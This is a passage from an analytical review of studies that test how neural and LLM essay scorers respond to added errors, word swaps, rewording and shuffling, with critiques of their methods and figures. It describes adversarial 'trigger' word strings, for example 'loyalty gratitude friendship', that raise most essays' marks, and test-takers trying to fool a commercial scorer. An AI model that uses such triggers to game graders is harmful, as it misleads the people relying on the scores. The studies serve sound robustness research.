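The table leaves out the grammar and word tests, but LSTM-MoT's overall figures show the same pattern for them. Its scores fell by an average of 27% for additions, 26.4% for deletions, and 23% for the group that includes grammar and word swaps. In each group, between 89% and 92% of essays did not rise in score. Kabra and colleagues call LSTM-MoT the best-performing scorer because it lowered the scores of most damaged essays. They may be right, but a scorer that rated every essay low relative to the baseline would produce the same figures.

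This casts doubt on the estimated penalties of 20% for LSTM-MoT and −5% for EASE. Comparisons between tests on the same scorer are more reliable, because a constant shift affects both tests and largely cancels out. One such comparison shows that scores fell more after grammatical damage than after word swaps. In another, on question 1, EASE raised the scores of 86% of the essays with added lyrics but only 16% of those with deletions, so the edits did have some effect on the direction of the change.

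The study has no control with undamaged copies of the essays, such as the baseline described earlier for prompted LLM scorers. Kumar and colleagues released the damaged essays, the notebook that creates them, and trained weights for LSTM-MoT and SkipFlow, so another team could run this control on at least those two scorers without retraining them.

### The human survey

Kabra and colleagues also asked 200 people to mark original and damaged essays. In the grammar test, 91.3% gave the damaged version a lower mark and 6.2% gave it a higher one. The average reduction was 39.5%, and the most common reasons were grammar, conventions and readability.

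This reduction is much larger than LSTM-MoT's average of 23%. People also agreed far more than the five scorers did about the direction of the change. If 200 human markers had scored the same essays, they would have produced hardly any reversals.

However, the survey probably exaggerates how many marks a human examiner would deduct. One group of participants saw the original essay with its mark and then marked the damaged version accordingly. The other group marked both versions. Both groups could see that the second text was a worse copy of the first, whereas an examiner sees only one version and must judge its argument and errors together. The known mark also gave the first group a fixed starting point for deductions, and Kabra and colleagues do not report the two groups' results separately.

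The tests used in the survey were also a selective sample. The researchers included a test if the scorers lowered more essays than they raised and the difference between the marks for the original and damaged essays was statistically significant. The early version of the paper also required an average fall of more than 10%. The later version requires an average rise of more than 10%, although both versions say the aim was to choose tests in which the scorers were most confident that the damaged essay was worse. The early wording leaves out the scorers' worst failures, while the later wording favours tests in which some marks moved a long way in the wrong direction. Under either wording, the survey can't show how people and scorers differ over damaged essays in general.

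The survey results do not include word swaps, so the study has no human marks to compare with its results for changed words. Word swaps may have failed the first condition, since three of the scorers raised the marks of more than half of the essays in the group of tests that includes them. A small gain after a careless synonym might be a fault in the scorer, or human markers might have overlooked the synonym too. The closest evidence comes from Singla and colleagues' study, in which the two experts usually recommended a lower mark after word replacements, but they judged different essays with different replacements.

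The survey table appears to contain a copying mistake, so its figures need some caution. Two unrelated tests, one that adds Wikipedia text and one that deletes random sentences, have identical figures in all three columns: an average reduction of 38.2%, with 87.2% of people marking lower and 11.3% higher. This does not directly affect the grammar row, where small errors would not overturn a majority of 91%.

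### Training a scorer on damaged essays

A scorer that has not learned from its training essays to penalise bad grammar could be trained on damaged essays with lower marks. Kabra and colleagues tried this, using the five tests in which human and computer marks differed most. They mixed equal numbers of original and damaged essays, and gave each damaged essay the original mark minus the average reduction from the survey, which was two points for broken grammar. They then tested the retrained scorer on the same kind of damage and on other kinds.

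Any improvement was marginal, and the researchers' account makes it hard to tell whether there was one. They report that a larger share of damaged essays was marked *higher*, which is worse by their own measures, and that this share grew most for the kind of damage used in training. The two versions of the paper also differ on whether the average rise or the average fall became smaller.

The choice of target marks may be part of the problem. Two points is 40% of the scale on question 2, close to the survey's 39.5%, but two-thirds of the scale on question 3 and only 7% on question 7. The paper presents results for these three questions and question 5. If the researchers subtracted two points everywhere, they trained the scorer to penalise the same damage heavily on some questions and lightly on others. An answer to question 3 with an original mark of 1 would also have had a target of −1, which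 is not on the scale.

A fixed deduction, even of the right size, also trains the scorer to take the same amount off an essay with broken grammar however many errors it contains. To follow a rubric like the GRE's, which allows a few errors, the scorer would need training essays with different amounts of damage, and human marks for each.

A scorer can also be designed to resist damage. Sharma and Kabra (2021), in *Feature Enhanced Capsule Networks for Robust Automatic Essay Scoring*, combined chosen features with a capsule network, which arranges its units in small groups that act together. They report that the scorer identified manipulated answers and gave them lower marks. This result covers manipulated answers as a whole, and the lower marks could come mainly from added or missing text, so it does not show that the scorer penalises bad grammar in particular.

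## Why neural scorers can overlook a changed word

Kabra and colleagues measured how much marks changed, but not which words the networks relied on. Two later studies, by a group including some of the same researchers, tried to find out. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) examined SkipFlow and a memory network on the ASAP essays. Singla and colleagues then repeated the tests, adding their BERT scorer, and published the journal version in 2023. SkipFlow and the memory network date from 2017, and stronger language models have since superseded all three scorers.

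### Dividing a mark among the words

Both studies used integrated gradients, a method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). It gives each word a share of the predicted mark, called the word's attribution.

A network represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The method starts from a blank baseline, where all these numbers are zero, and moves them in small steps towards their values in the real essay. At each step it calculates a gradient for each number, meaning how fast the mark would rise if that number alone went up slightly. The share for number i is:

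share_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the scorer, x is the essay, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the essay. The integral is the average gradient between the baseline and the essay, and the term in front is the distance between them. A word's share is the sum of the shares of the numbers that represent it, and it can be negative.

The average matters because the gradient at the end point alone can mislead. Suppose the mark rises by one point as an input number goes from 0 to 1, then stays level, and the number for this essay is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so using it alone would give the number no credit for the rise. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying that by 2 credits the number with the full point.

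The shares always add up to the essay's mark minus the baseline's mark. Parekh and colleagues treat this as the whole mark because, they reason, an empty essay should get zero. Their memory network doesn't seem to have given empty essays zero. On question 7, marked out of 30, removing every word lowered its marks by an average of only 20% of the scale, or 6 points. An essay with 18 points would have kept about 12 after losing all its words.

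### Replacing a fifth of the words

Parekh and colleagues ranked the words in each essay by their shares, then replaced the top 10% and the bottom 10% with similar words. They chose the replacements by distance in GloVe, a public set of word vectors based on which words occur together in a large body of text. SkipFlow's marks changed by 4.8% on average and the memory network's by 2.4%. If these are percentages of the scale, 4.8% is about 1.4 marks on question 7 but 0.14 of a mark on question 3. The researchers do not say how many marks rose or fell.

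This was a much heavier substitution than the 5% that Bejar and colleagues tried on E-rater, and it included the words that supposedly mattered most. The changes in marks look very small for so much damage, but the memory network's marks could not have changed much. Its 2.4% change is about an eighth of what it lost on question 7 when every word was removed.

Word order also mattered little. Shuffling all the words in an essay changed SkipFlow's marks by about 7% and the memory network's by about 1%. When the researchers cut one essay down to the 40% of its words with the highest shares, SkipFlow's mark rose from 20 to 21 and the memory network's stayed at 18. They concluded that these scorers treat an essay as a "word-soup", an unordered collection in which a few words determine the mark. If so, a grammatical error that only rearranges words would barely lower the mark.

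The memory network's design supports this reading. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Model for Automated Grading* represents an essay as a weighted sum of its words' GloVe vectors. The weights depend on position, but swapping two neighbouring words in a 350-word essay changes each word's weight by at most 1/350. The network therefore receives almost the same input for "the girl walks" and "the walks girl".

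The memory network's marks also changed by only 2% when Parekh and colleagues gave it essays from the sentence-shuffling part of the five-scorer test. This strengthens the suspicion that something other than the edits caused many of the large changes in that test.

SkipFlow reads an essay's words in sequence, so it could in principle detect bad word order. But Parekh and colleagues found that almost none of its score could be attributed to anything after the first 30% of an essay, so later errors would lower the mark very little. The text preparation in *SkipFlow* (Tay, Phan and colleagues, 2017) also removes some errors, because it converts everything to lower case and keeps only the 4,000 most frequent words. A missing capital letter therefore cannot affect the mark, and the network probably handles rare misspellings as if they were all the same word.

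### One wrong word

Suppose a student writes "Computers help us keep in touch" and a tester replaces "keep" with "retain". The two words are synonyms in some sentences, but "retain in touch" is wrong. Now take a simplified scorer in which each word has a vector of two numbers. The scorer turns each vector into points, five times the first number plus twice the second, and the mark is the average over all the words. The numbers are invented:

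| Word | Vector | Points |
|---|---|---|
| keep | (0.60, 0.20) | 3.40 |
| retain | (0.55, 0.30) | 3.35 |
| banana | (−0.70, 0.90) | −1.70 |

In a 350-word essay, the replacement changes the mark by (3.35 − 3.40)/350, a loss of about 0.0001. Even "banana" would lower the mark by only 0.015. If the tester replaced 70 words and each new word scored 0.05 points less than the original, the mark would fall by 0.01. It would fall by less if some of the new words scored higher than the originals.

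"Retain" gets 3.35 points whatever words surround it, because the calculation has no term for the combination "retain in touch". Many grammatical errors also have little effect on the mark. "Walk" and "walks", for example, occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors, which means an agreement error loses few points. Opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" also tend to have similar vectors, so replacing one with the other can reverse the meaning of a sentence and barely change the mark.

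Real networks have further layers that can learn to respond to combinations of words.

### The BERT scorer

A BERT scorer may also overlook "retain in touch", even though BERT's vector for a word depends on the words around it. Singla and colleagues tested 100 essays for each of the eight questions. The same kind of replacement changed the BERT scorer's marks by 3% on average, as did shuffling the sentences. They concluded that this scorer too behaved as if the essay were an unordered collection of words.

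The evidence is weaker for the BERT scorer than for the memory network. Most of the BERT scorer's attribution went to markers that the software adds at the start and end of a text, so the ranking is little evidence of which words mattered. Deletions also affected its marks. On question 7, deleting the 20% of words with the lowest shares of attribution reduced the marks of 88% of essays, by an average of 5% of the scale, or 1.5 marks. The scorer's QWK still stayed high, which can happen when most marks fall by a similar amount.

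SkipFlow's results also changed between the two studies. Replacing words now moved its marks by 9.8%, twice the earlier figure. Deleting a fifth of the words on question 7 lowered 96% of its marks by an average of 11% of the scale, whereas in 2020 it had lowered 18% of them by about 1%. The memory network's figures for both tests stayed the same. Singla and colleagues may have used a newly trained copy of SkipFlow, in which case two copies of one design can penalise the same edit very differently. (Their text gives an average of 4.2% for the three scorers after word replacement, but the figures in their table average 5.1%.)

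In one of their examples, three scorers gave the same essay very different scores, but each score changed by only one point when the essay was reduced to 40% of its words, in random order. SkipFlow's score went from 25 out of 30 to 26, the memory network's from 16 to 15, and the BERT scorer's from 4 to 5.

### Three added words

The same scorers could also be oversensitive. Singla and colleagues looked for "triggers", short strings of words that would push up or pull down the mark of almost any essay. Their program started with "the" repeated, used gradients to find replacements likely to move the mark in the desired direction, and kept the best combinations. These are the shares of essays that moved as intended, from the lowest to the highest of five questions:

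| Scorer | Raised by 3 words | Raised by 20 words | Lowered by 3 words | Lowered by 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | 43–100% | 67–100% | 14–81% | 27–99% |
| BERT | 46–89% | 61–95% | 27–77% | 49–89% |
| Memory network | 41–89% | 71–100% | 15–80% | 20–94% |

The paper's main figure, that a few words change the marks of about 95% of essays, is therefore close to the best case. But some of the changes were large. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to answers to question 5 raised every SkipFlow mark, by an average of two marks out of four.

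A plain average could not produce such a jump. In the simplified scorer above, each of the three words would have to be worth about 100 points to raise a 150-word answer by two marks. So if these networks treat an essay as a collection of words, they must weight a few words far more heavily than the rest.

Many triggers were rare words that occurred more often than chance in training essays with a particular mark. Some were misspellings, such as "wich", which was associated with a mark of 1 on question 4, and "conclution", which was associated with 0. A scorer can therefore take marks off for a misspelling because it was more common in weak training essays, without measuring spelling in general. A misspelling that never appeared in the training essays would not be penalised in this way.

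### Human raters and detectors

Singla and colleagues had two expert raters compare 50 altered essays from each test with the originals. Both raters always said the mark should fall for shuffled and shortened essays. They usually said the same for replaced words, but agreed slightly less (a kappa of 0.85). For triggers, they recommended only a small reduction. The raters didn't give new marks, so we can't judge from their answers whether a 3% change for replaced words was too small.

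The researchers built two detectors to flag suspicious essays for a human marker, rather than repairing the scorers. The first is a small network that uses the words' shares of attribution to predict whether an essay contains a trigger, since trigger words got about three times as much attribution as ordinary words. Its average accuracy was 94.3% on test sets of 600 essays per question, half of them with triggers absent from its training data.

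The second detector is designed to detect damaged language. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on normal essays and measured each essay's perplexity, which is high when the model gives the actual words low probabilities. Another program learned the usual range of perplexity and flagged essays outside it. On the three questions reported, the detector correctly classified at least 98% of shuffled essays, all the BABEL essays and about 99% of normal ones, but only 80% to 83% of essays with replaced words.

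In a small pilot with a language-testing company, 3 experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool the company's scorer. The detectors did well against most tricks, with an F1 score of 0.89 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). For bad grammar and partly repeated questions, F1 was only 0.48. Bad grammar was especially hard to detect when it affected only a few sentences. Bad grammar is also a poor reason to flag an essay, since honest candidates make grammatical errors too. These errors should lower the score by a suitable amount, which a detector does not calculate.

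### Errors that involve more than one word

Integrated gradients assigns each word its own share of the score, but grammar mostly depends on how words fit together. In "he have", neither word is wrong by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not address such interactions.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extended integrated gradients to pairs of words and tested the extension on "this movie was not bad". A small version of BERT classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence. The pair "not bad" had a positive effect, although "bad" had a negative one. Shares assigned to single words do not show the pair's effect separately. Parekh and colleagues had inferred that their scorers had not learned grammar, partly because ungrammatical phrases contained words with both positive and negative shares. That inference does not hold,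 because a network that responded to syntax could produce the same mixture.

The path from the baseline is another weakness. A point halfway between zero and the vector for "keep" is not a word, so the method relies on the network's response to inputs that no essay contains. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant that searches for nearby real words instead. More generally, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for moderately rich kinds of model, methods like integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. It also found that running the model many times can work better, once the researcher has defined the question.

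These objections don't undermine the perturbation results, which come from running the scorers on altered essays. Even if the shares are unreliable, the replacement test still changed a fifth of the words, though perhaps not the most influential ones. The explanation for the results is less certain. The memory network's design also supports it, but the BERT scorer doesn't have the same design limitation, and *Beyond Agreement* (2024) later found that BERT-like scorers were sensitive to word order.

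## BERT-type scorers and language models compared on the same errors

Kabra and colleagues and Singla and colleagues tested scorers that had learned from marked essays, but not prompted LLMs. *Beyond Agreement*, published by Yupei Wang, Renfen Hu and Zhe Zhao in November 2024, compares the marks that three BERT-type scorers and four large language models gave to essays altered in eight ways. Six of the alterations change the errors or the wording, and the other two shuffle whole sentences. Newer models have since replaced all seven scorers, so the penalties may be quite different today. The study is now mainly useful for comparing penalties across types of error and types of scorer.

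### The essays and the scorers

The first set, TOEFL11, contains 12,100 essays that native speakers of 11 languages wrote for the TOEFL in 2006 and 2007. At least two trained raters marked each essay out of 5, as Gayed (2026) explains in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. ETS averaged the marks if they were no more than a point apart and otherwise brought in a third rater. The public collection labels each essay only as low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The researchers used 1,100 essays for testing.

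The second set, ELLIPSE, has 6,482 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, with marks from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The researchers kept 2,568 of the essays for testing.

The BERT-type scorers were BERT itself and two later variants, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all fine-tuned on marked essays from the same collection. On ELLIPSE they learned to predict the mark directly. On TOEFL11 they learned to estimate the probability of each band, and the researchers converted the probabilities into a mark:

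mark = 1 × P(low) + 3 × P(medium) + 5 × P(high)

The language models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained the rubric and the essay to mark. In the few-shot setting, it also contained three marked essays, one weak, one middling and one strong. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on between 50 and 800 marked essays. On TOEFL11, the few-shot models had to answer with a band, which is too coarse to measure small changes. The few-shot penalties therefore come only from ELLIPSE.

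### How the researchers altered the essays

Three of the alterations each add errors by rule to half of the sentences. In those sentences, one misspells 30% of the words, another swaps the order of 30% of the words, and the third breaks subject-verb agreement. For example, the invented sentence "My sister plans to study abroad" might become "My sistre plans to stydy abroad" after misspelling or "Sister my plans study to abroad" after swapping, and it becomes "My sister plan to study abroad" with an agreement error.

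In a fourth alteration, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the spelling, punctuation and grammar, with instructions to keep the student's words, sentence structure and length. The rise in the mark after correction measures how much the student's own mistakes had lowered it. Real scorers have to deal with such mistakes, so this test is more realistic than one with artificial errors.

For the last two language tests, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the corrected essay in more complex or simpler language. Both versions change the sentence structure as well as the vocabulary. In one example, the student wrote "open my own personal store". The complex version has "inaugurate my own boutique" and calls the shop an "emporium", while the simpler version has "open my own store".

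The researchers measured seven properties of each version to check whether GPT-4 had changed only what it was meant to change. These included length, the variety and rarity of the words, and the number of errors per word that a grammar checker found. Correction greatly reduced the errors and left the vocabulary and sentence structure almost unchanged. Complex rewording made the vocabulary rarer and more varied without much change in length. Simplification made the essays somewhat shorter, so a lower mark for simpler wording could partly be a penalty for being shorter.

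They checked the meaning by having another program turn each text into a long list of numbers and calculating how similar the lists were, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. These are the average similarities to the original essays:

| GPT-4's version | TOEFL11 | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0.935 | 0.942 |
| Simpler wording | 0.816 | 0.849 |
| More complex wording | 0.760 | 0.749 |

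Correction therefore changed the content very little. The other figures are harder to interpret because there is no threshold at which the meaning counts as changed. In the shop example, the student planned to learn how to "invest my money", and the simpler version replaced this with "use my money well".

The similarity figures cover only the three kinds of text that GPT-4 wrote. The heavy misspelling must have obscured the meaning in places. One damaged essay contains "btother", "ty" and "actvity", and in its feedback GPT-4 called one of the essay's sentences difficult to understand. The spelling penalty in this study therefore includes a penalty for lost meaning. Changing one kind of error without changing others is generally difficult. In an example from *Inside the Scorer* (2026), which tests how 25 language models represent rubric criteria internally, the version with damaged spelling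 also lost capital letters.

### The penalty for each kind of error

These are the mean changes in mark on TOEFL11, with the language models in the zero-shot setting. A minus sign means a penalty:

| Scorer | Errors corrected | Words misspelled | Agreement broken | Word order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +1.03 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −1.26 |
| RoBERTa | +0.99 | −0.79 | −0.45 | −1.13 |
| DeBERTa | +1.19 | −0.92 | −0.35 | −1.24 |
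| GPT-3.5 | +0.64 | −0.76 | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| GPT-4 | +0.92 | −0.80 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.58 | −0.37 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Llama-3-70B | +0.64 | −0.56 | −0.24 | −0.41 |

All seven scorers lowered their average mark for every kind of added error, and they did the same on ELLIPSE. The size of the penalty varied widely. Agreement errors lowered the average mark by 2% to 11% of the four-point range between 1 and 5, misspellings by 9% to 23%, and swapped words by 4% to 32%. The largest penalty for swapped words was more than seven times the smallest. Judging by the gains after correction, the students' own mistakes had lowered their marks by 15% to 30% of the range.

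The scorers also differed in which errors they penalised most. The BERT-type scorers penalised word-order errors most. GPT-3.5 and both Llama models penalised spelling errors more than word-order errors, and GPT-4 penalised the two equally. On ELLIPSE, all four language models penalised misspelling more than swapped words, while the BERT-type scorers penalised them about the same.

The researchers observe that the BERT-type scorers often reacted more strongly to errors than the language models did. Some of that difference comes from the formula that turns bands into marks, which places the three bands at 1, 3 and 5 instead of at their midpoints of 1.5, 3 and 4.5. With the midpoints, every change in a BERT-type scorer's marks on TOEFL11 would be a quarter smaller. BERT's penalty for misspelling would be 0.69, less than GPT-4's 0.80, and its penalty for word order would be 0.95, still somewhat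 more than GPT-4's.

ELLIPSE avoids this problem because all the scorers predicted marks directly. Misspelling lowered scores by 0.50 to 0.64 with the BERT-type scorers, 0.60 with GPT-3.5 and 0.64 with GPT-4. Swapped words lowered them by 0.54 to 0.64 with the BERT-type scorers and 0.56 with GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore penalised errors about as much as the BERT-type scorers did, and the two Llama models penalised them much less.

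A scorer's penalty also depended on the essays. RoBERTa's penalty for agreement errors was the largest of the seven on TOEFL11, at 0.45, but only 0.11 on ELLIPSE. GPT-4's penalty changed little, from 0.35 to 0.30, and was the largest on ELLIPSE. RoBERTa's penalty may have varied more because each RoBERTa scorer had learned from the human marks in its own collection, whereas GPT-4 followed a rubric both times.

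The essays had far fewer agreement errors than misspellings, which may be why agreement errors look like the mildest damage in the table. ELLIPSE essays average 428 words (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*). Misspelling 30% of the words in half of the sentences would damage about 64 words in an essay of that length. If sentences average 18 words and each damaged sentence gets one agreement error, the same essay would contain about 12 agreement errors. On these assumptions, GPT-4 took off 0.025 points per agreement error and 0.010 per misspelled word, while BERT took off about 0.008 and 0.009 respectively. GPT-4 may therefore have treated an agreement error as more serious than a misspelling, although penalties may not grow in proportion to the number of errors.

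The BERT-type scorers could also miss some of the errors because they read only the first 512 tokens of an essay, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many ELLIPSE essays are longer than that, and errors past that point don't affect the score. Misspellings can also reduce how much of an essay is read, because these models usually break an unfamiliar spelling into several tokens. Part of the spelling penalty could therefore be due to the missing text.

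Some marks may also have risen even where the average fell, and the study does not report how many did. The confidence interval for Llama-3-8B's average penalty for agreement errors, 0.07 plus or minus 0.018, allows a rough estimate. If it is a 95% interval, the changes for individual essays had a standard deviation of about 0.3. Llama-3-8B gave marks in half points. If every change was half a point, about a quarter of the essays lost marks and an eighth gained. If some essays lost a full point or more, far fewer may have gained, or none. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero but do not report marking the originals twice, so we can't tell how many of the gains would have occurred without the added errors.

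The TOEFL rubric in the prompts gives some idea of how large the penalties should have been. It allows minor errors in an essay scoring 5 and occasional minor errors in one scoring 4, while an essay scoring 2 shows "an accumulation of errors in sentence structure and/or usage". A strong essay with an agreement error in every second sentence has more than occasional errors, so Llama-3-8B's average penalty of 0.07 looks too small. The rubric does not mention spelling by name, yet the language models took off up to 0.80 for it. They may have counted misspellings as wrong words or penalised the loss of clarity.

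No human marked the altered essays. The researchers used the rubrics to determine the expected direction of each score change, but the rubrics don't establish whether a penalty of 0.35 or 1.26 is right. The right penalty is harder to judge because the altered essays had unusually many errors; few candidates misspell one word in seven. The study also did not vary the number of errors, and a scorer that deducts a full point for errors in half the sentences might deduct nothing for two or three errors.

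### More complex and simpler wording

These are the mean changes in mark for the reworded essays, again with the language models used zero-shot. The ELLIPSE figures for GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B come from a smaller sample of the test essays.

| Scorer | Complex, TOEFL11 | Complex, ELLIPSE | Simpler, TOEFL11 | Simpler, ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| RoBERTa | +0.24 | +0.25 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
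| DeBERTa | +0.33 | −0.08 | −0.27 | +0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.27 | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4 | +0.66 | +0.96 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.57 | +0.70 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| Llama-3-70B | +1.19 | +1.63 | −0.17 | +0.03 |

On TOEFL11, complex rewording raised every scorer's average mark, by 6% to 30% of the scale. Llama-3-70B, which penalised errors lightly, raised marks for complexity by far the most. On ELLIPSE, the increase was 1.63, or 41% of the scale, four times its penalty for misspelling.

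On TOEFL11, simpler wording lowered the language models' scores much less than BERT's. BERT took off 0.69, though part of that may be for the shorter text. GPT-3.5's average did not change, and the other three language models took off between 0.11 and 0.24. On ELLIPSE, none of the four language models took off more than 0.05. The researchers note that ELLIPSE essays already tend to use simple words and sentences, so GPT-4 may have had little to simplify.

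Four results went against expectation, and their published confidence intervals all exclude zero. DeBERTa lowered its marks on ELLIPSE by 0.08 for complex wording. GPT-3.5 and a copy of it fine-tuned on 50 essays each raised their marks by 0.08 for simpler wording, and Llama-3-70B raised its marks by 0.03. These changes are at most 2% of the scale, so they matter mainly as evidence that not every scorer rewards elaborate language.

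It is unclear which essays the table compares. The study's general formula subtracts the mark for the original essay, but GPT-4 made the reworded versions from the corrected essay. If the comparison is with the original, the reworded versions should have gained from the corrections too. BERT's marks rose by 1.03 after correction alone and by only 0.42 after complex rewording, so the complex language itself would have lowered them by 0.61. By the same calculation, complex language would have lowered the average marks of five of the seven scorers, made almost no difference to Llama-3-8B's, and raised only Llama-3-70B's.

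The comparison is more likely to be with the corrected essay. The researchers report that complex rewording hardly changed the number of errors per word, which is hard to explain if the comparison text still contained the student's mistakes. It would also be odd if ELLIPSE essays lost their errors, became simpler and still got almost the same marks from all seven scorers.

If so, the maximum mark limited how far the BERT-type scorers could raise marks on TOEFL11. In the whole collection, 11% of the essays are in the low band, 54% in the medium and 35% in the high, which gives an average of about 3.5 under the researchers' formula. If DeBERTa's original marks had the same average, correction raised it to about 4.7 and complex rewording raised it to about 5, the maximum, leaving almost no room for a larger reward. The language models tended to give lower marks, which left more room for a rise,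 so the table does not prove that they reward complex language more than BERT-type scorers do.

GPT-4 may have favoured its own style when it marked texts it had written. On TOEFL11 it gave a larger reward for correction than any of the other language models. For complex rewording, however, Llama-3-70B gave almost twice the reward that GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 favouring its own work cannot be the main explanation for the gains. The researchers also had Llama-3-70B produce a set of rewritten essays, but used only GPT-4's in the scoring tests because these were more consistent. Scoring both sets would have shown how much the results depend on which model wrote the rewrite. GPT-4 did not write the added errors, so a preference for its own style would not affect how it scored them.

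These results concern careful rewriting of whole essays, but automatically replacing single words can have the opposite effect. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered students' short answers with the same software that *Beyond Agreement* used for misspelling. Synonym replacement reduced the reliability of the language model's grading more than any other change, including typing errors. The model sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong because the synonym changed the meaning or did not fit the grammar.

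### High agreement with human marks, but a narrower response

The BERT-type scorers agreed with human marks far better than the zero-shot language models did. On TOEFL11, the BERT-type scorers had a QWK of about 0.74, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5, 0.38 for GPT-4, 0.39 for Llama-3-70B and 0.30 for Llama-3-8B. But the language models responded to more of the rubric criteria.

The BERT-type scorers and the language models differed when the researchers shuffled sentences, which damages an essay's organisation but leaves each sentence intact. Shuffling the whole essay lowered the average mark on TOEFL11 by 0.42 with GPT-3.5 and 0.29 with GPT-4, but by only 0.01 with BERT, 0.02 with RoBERTa and 0.06 with DeBERTa. All the rubrics the researchers consulted include organisation, so a scorer that does not respond to it is overstable.

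RoBERTa is a partial exception. It took off 0.19 when the sentences moved only within their paragraphs, more than either Llama model did. Strangely, the milder shuffle had the larger effect, though on ELLIPSE the pattern was reversed.

Singla and colleagues' BERT scorer also changed its marks very little when sentences were shuffled. In *Beyond Agreement*, however, swapping words within sentences lowered marks by up to 1.26 points, so these scorers did respond to word order. They could still match human marks without responding to organisation, because well-organised essays usually also have fewer errors and a wider vocabulary.

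The researchers attribute much of the language models' low QWK to harsh marking. It does not mean that the models ranked the essays badly or ignored the rubric. Somewhat newer models also mark harshly. When Kucia and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B mark separate criteria on ELLIPSE, its marks were about one point below the human ones for both grammar and conventions, but only 0.12 below for cohesion. Its QWK was 0.20 for grammar and 0.57 for cohesion. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human markers are more lenient about form as long as the message is clear. A model can be this harsh without penalising added errors heavily.

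### Example essays and fine-tuning

Showing a model some marked essays changed its penalties, but different models changed in different ways. These are the results on ELLIPSE:

| Scorer and setting | QWK | Words misspelled | Agreement broken | Word order swapped | Complex wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.19 | −0.35 | +0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.38 | −0.46 | −0.15 | −0.31 | +0.36 |
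| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 100 | 0.63 | −0.95 | −0.26 | −0.58 | +0.88 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.26 | −0.64 | −0.30 | −0.56 | +0.96 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 0.47 | −0.71 | −0.27 | −0.56 | +0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B, zero-shot | 0.35 | −0.31 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B, few-shot | 0.05 | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Llama-3-70B, zero-shot | 0.18 | −0.41 | −0.11 | −0.19 | +1.63 |
| Llama-3-70B, few-shot | 0.50 | −0.54 | −0.12 | −0.24 | +1.08 |

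Giving GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B three examples greatly improved their agreement with human marks and slightly increased their penalty for misspelling. It also reduced their reward for complex wording by about a third. The researchers think the examples made the models less strict. Higher marks for the original essays would leave more room to fall and less room to rise, which fits both the larger penalty and the smaller reward.

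The researchers conclude that examples and fine-tuning considerably improve agreement and preserve the models' response to the rubric. Their figures for few-shot prompting support this only for the two larger models. GPT-3.5's QWK fell slightly and its penalties became smaller. Llama-3-8B's QWK fell almost to zero, and it stopped responding to nearly all changes to the essays, which would happen if it gave most essays about the same mark.

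Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on just 100 essays raised its QWK on ELLIPSE to 0.63, not far below BERT's 0.68, and also increased its penalties. Its penalty for misspelling, 0.95, was larger than that of any BERT-type scorer on ELLIPSE. A scorer can therefore agree well with human marks and still respond to many kinds of change. Gayed has since fine-tuned a newer open model, Gemma 3, on 480 TOEFL essays about two questions and used it to mark all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays, which answer eight other questions. It reached a QWK of 0.70, close to the BERT-type scorers' 0.74. Gayed did not introduce errors into the essays, so Gemma's penalty for errors is unknown.

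Penalties varied erratically with the number of training essays. In the copies of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 ELLIPSE essays, the penalties for agreement errors were 0.14, 0.26, 0.01, 0.30 and 0.23. The copy trained on 200 essays had essentially no penalty for these errors, and it also penalised misspelling much less than the copies trained on 100 and 400. Yet the researchers report that QWK with human marks had almost levelled off by 200 essays, at about BERT's level. The copies trained on 200 and 400 essays therefore differ little in QWK, even though only the second penalised agreement errors.

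The researchers say that the amount of training data had a limited effect on the model's responses. That is reasonable for correction and complex wording, for which all five copies raised scores substantially, but not for agreement errors. They report only one copy for each training-set size, so the odd result at 200 essays may come from the essays in that sample or from chance in training. Training several copies on different samples of 200 essays would help to settle this.

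### What the feedback reveals

A language model that barely lowers an essay's mark for damage might still mention the damage in its feedback. To test this, the researchers had few-shot GPT-4 mark ELLIPSE essays and then write feedback on organisation, language use and conventions. They collected 200 pairs of feedback texts, 25 for each kind of change, with each pair covering an original essay and its altered version.

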